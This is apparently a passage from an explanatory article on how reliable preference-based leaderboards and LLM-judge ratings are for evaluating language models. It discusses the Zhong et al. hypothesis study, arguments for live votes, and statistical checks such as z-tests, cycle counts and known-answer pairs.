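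Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, examined a similar use of ratings in more detail. They took 988 cases from research papers, company filings, reports on computer failures and accident investigations, and removed the conclusions. Fifteen language models then proposed hypotheses from the remaining facts. A model judge compared the proposals in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders, and the team fitted a Bradley–Terry model with Davidson's term for ties.

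Experts and the model judge each evaluated 1,500 comparisons, and their overall rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.90. The correlation varied by field, from 0.97 in financial analysis to 0.53 in biomedical science. At 0.53, the judge and the experts ranked nearly a quarter of all pairs in opposite orders, so the overall figure overstates how reliable the ratings are in biomedical science.

The researchers also entered the hypotheses from the original documents as an anonymous competitor, which came fourth out of 16, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.4. On accident investigations it came second, 47 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, although official investigators had reached those conclusions with far more evidence. The judge may still have judged correctly, because its instructions rewarded breadth, insight and usefulness as well as grounding in the facts. A high rating therefore means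 that a set of hypotheses is promising, but not necessarily that it is true.

In a further check on submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, hypotheses from accepted papers rated 47 Elo points higher than those from rejected ones. The direction is encouraging, but peer reviewers also judge papers before anyone knows whether the ideas will last.

### The case for preference ratings

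Defenders of preference ratings can accept most of these criticisms. Many requests have no correct answer, and for these, user preference is a large part of quality. The person who asked for a poem or a travel plan is the best available judge of which reply they wanted, and experts who disagree about such requests aren't necessarily wrong.

Live votes also avoid some problems of fixed tests. Models may have seen a public test's questions during training, and a fixed set soon becomes too easy. Users' prompts also cover more subjects than most test designers would have thought of. When LMSYS sorted its users' prompts by subject, it found 600 clusters, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts.

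Scores for individual answers have their own weaknesses. In the scientific fields that Zhong and colleagues studied, 95% to 98% of the judge's scores were at least 4 out of 5, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. (The paper also points out that the ratings spread over hundreds of points while the scores stayed within one. That comparison means nothing by itself, because the size of an Elo point is a convention.)

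If all models make factual errors equally often, votes from people who miss those errors favour no model, just as random votes don't. These votes put models in the wrong order only if the models that make more errors also write in a style that voters like. That can happen, especially if companies train their models on user votes or test many private versions on Arena and release the most popular one.

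This evidence is a good reason to use ratings to predict which model people similar to the raters will prefer for similar requests, but a much weaker reason to rely on them in medicine, law or engineering, where users often ask because they can't check the answer.

### Checks a user can run

Anyone with the individual votes can test whether a rating deserves this trust. The first step is to compare predicted and observed win rates for each pair. Averages for each model won't do, since a fit matches those automatically. For a pair with n votes and a predicted win rate p, calculate

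z = (observed win rate − p)/√(p(1 − p)/n)

If Bradley–Terry holds, the squares of these z values should add up to roughly the number of pairs minus the number of models, plus one. In the example from Bertrand and colleagues with 100 votes per pair, the z values are 2.8, −3.0 and 3.3, and their squares add up to about 28. The expected total is 1, and anything above 3.8 would be suspicious. Frequent ties make the total too small, so they are best treated separately. With very many votes, the size of the differences matters more than the total.

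Chance alone can produce a cycle, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Among three equally good models, this happens a quarter of the time. Twenty such models make 1,140 trios, so about 285 would form cycles by chance, and a long list of cycles therefore proves nothing. A cycle is worth taking seriously if all three majorities are at least two standard errors from an even split, which is 60 votes for a pair with 100 votes. Among equal models, chance would produce such a cycle in only about two trios in 100,000.

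One way to look for differences between groups is to split the votes by language, subject or type of user, fit each group's ratings to half of its votes, and check whether they predict the other half better than the overall ratings do. Repeating this with random groups of the same size shows how much difference chance makes. Small groups need a penalty that pulls their ratings towards the overall ones, and each group's comparison graph has to be connected. Moondra and colleagues mention an Italian creative-writing group in which Llama 4 Maverick had beaten GPT-4.1 mini and o3 had beaten an Amazon model. The fit ranked all four models even though no comparisons linked the two pairs.

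None of these checks can reveal an error that all the judges share. To detect one, the evaluator has to include some comparisons in which the better answer is known, such as a correct answer against a copy with a wrong dose or date. The two should have the same length and format, and judges shouldn't know which comparisons are tests. With 100 such pairs, the margin of error on the judges' success rate is at most about ten percentage points. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the ratings based on crowd workers' votes imply that the workers would choose a correct answer over one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts. An evaluator who finds a figure near 59% should get better judges before collecting more votes.
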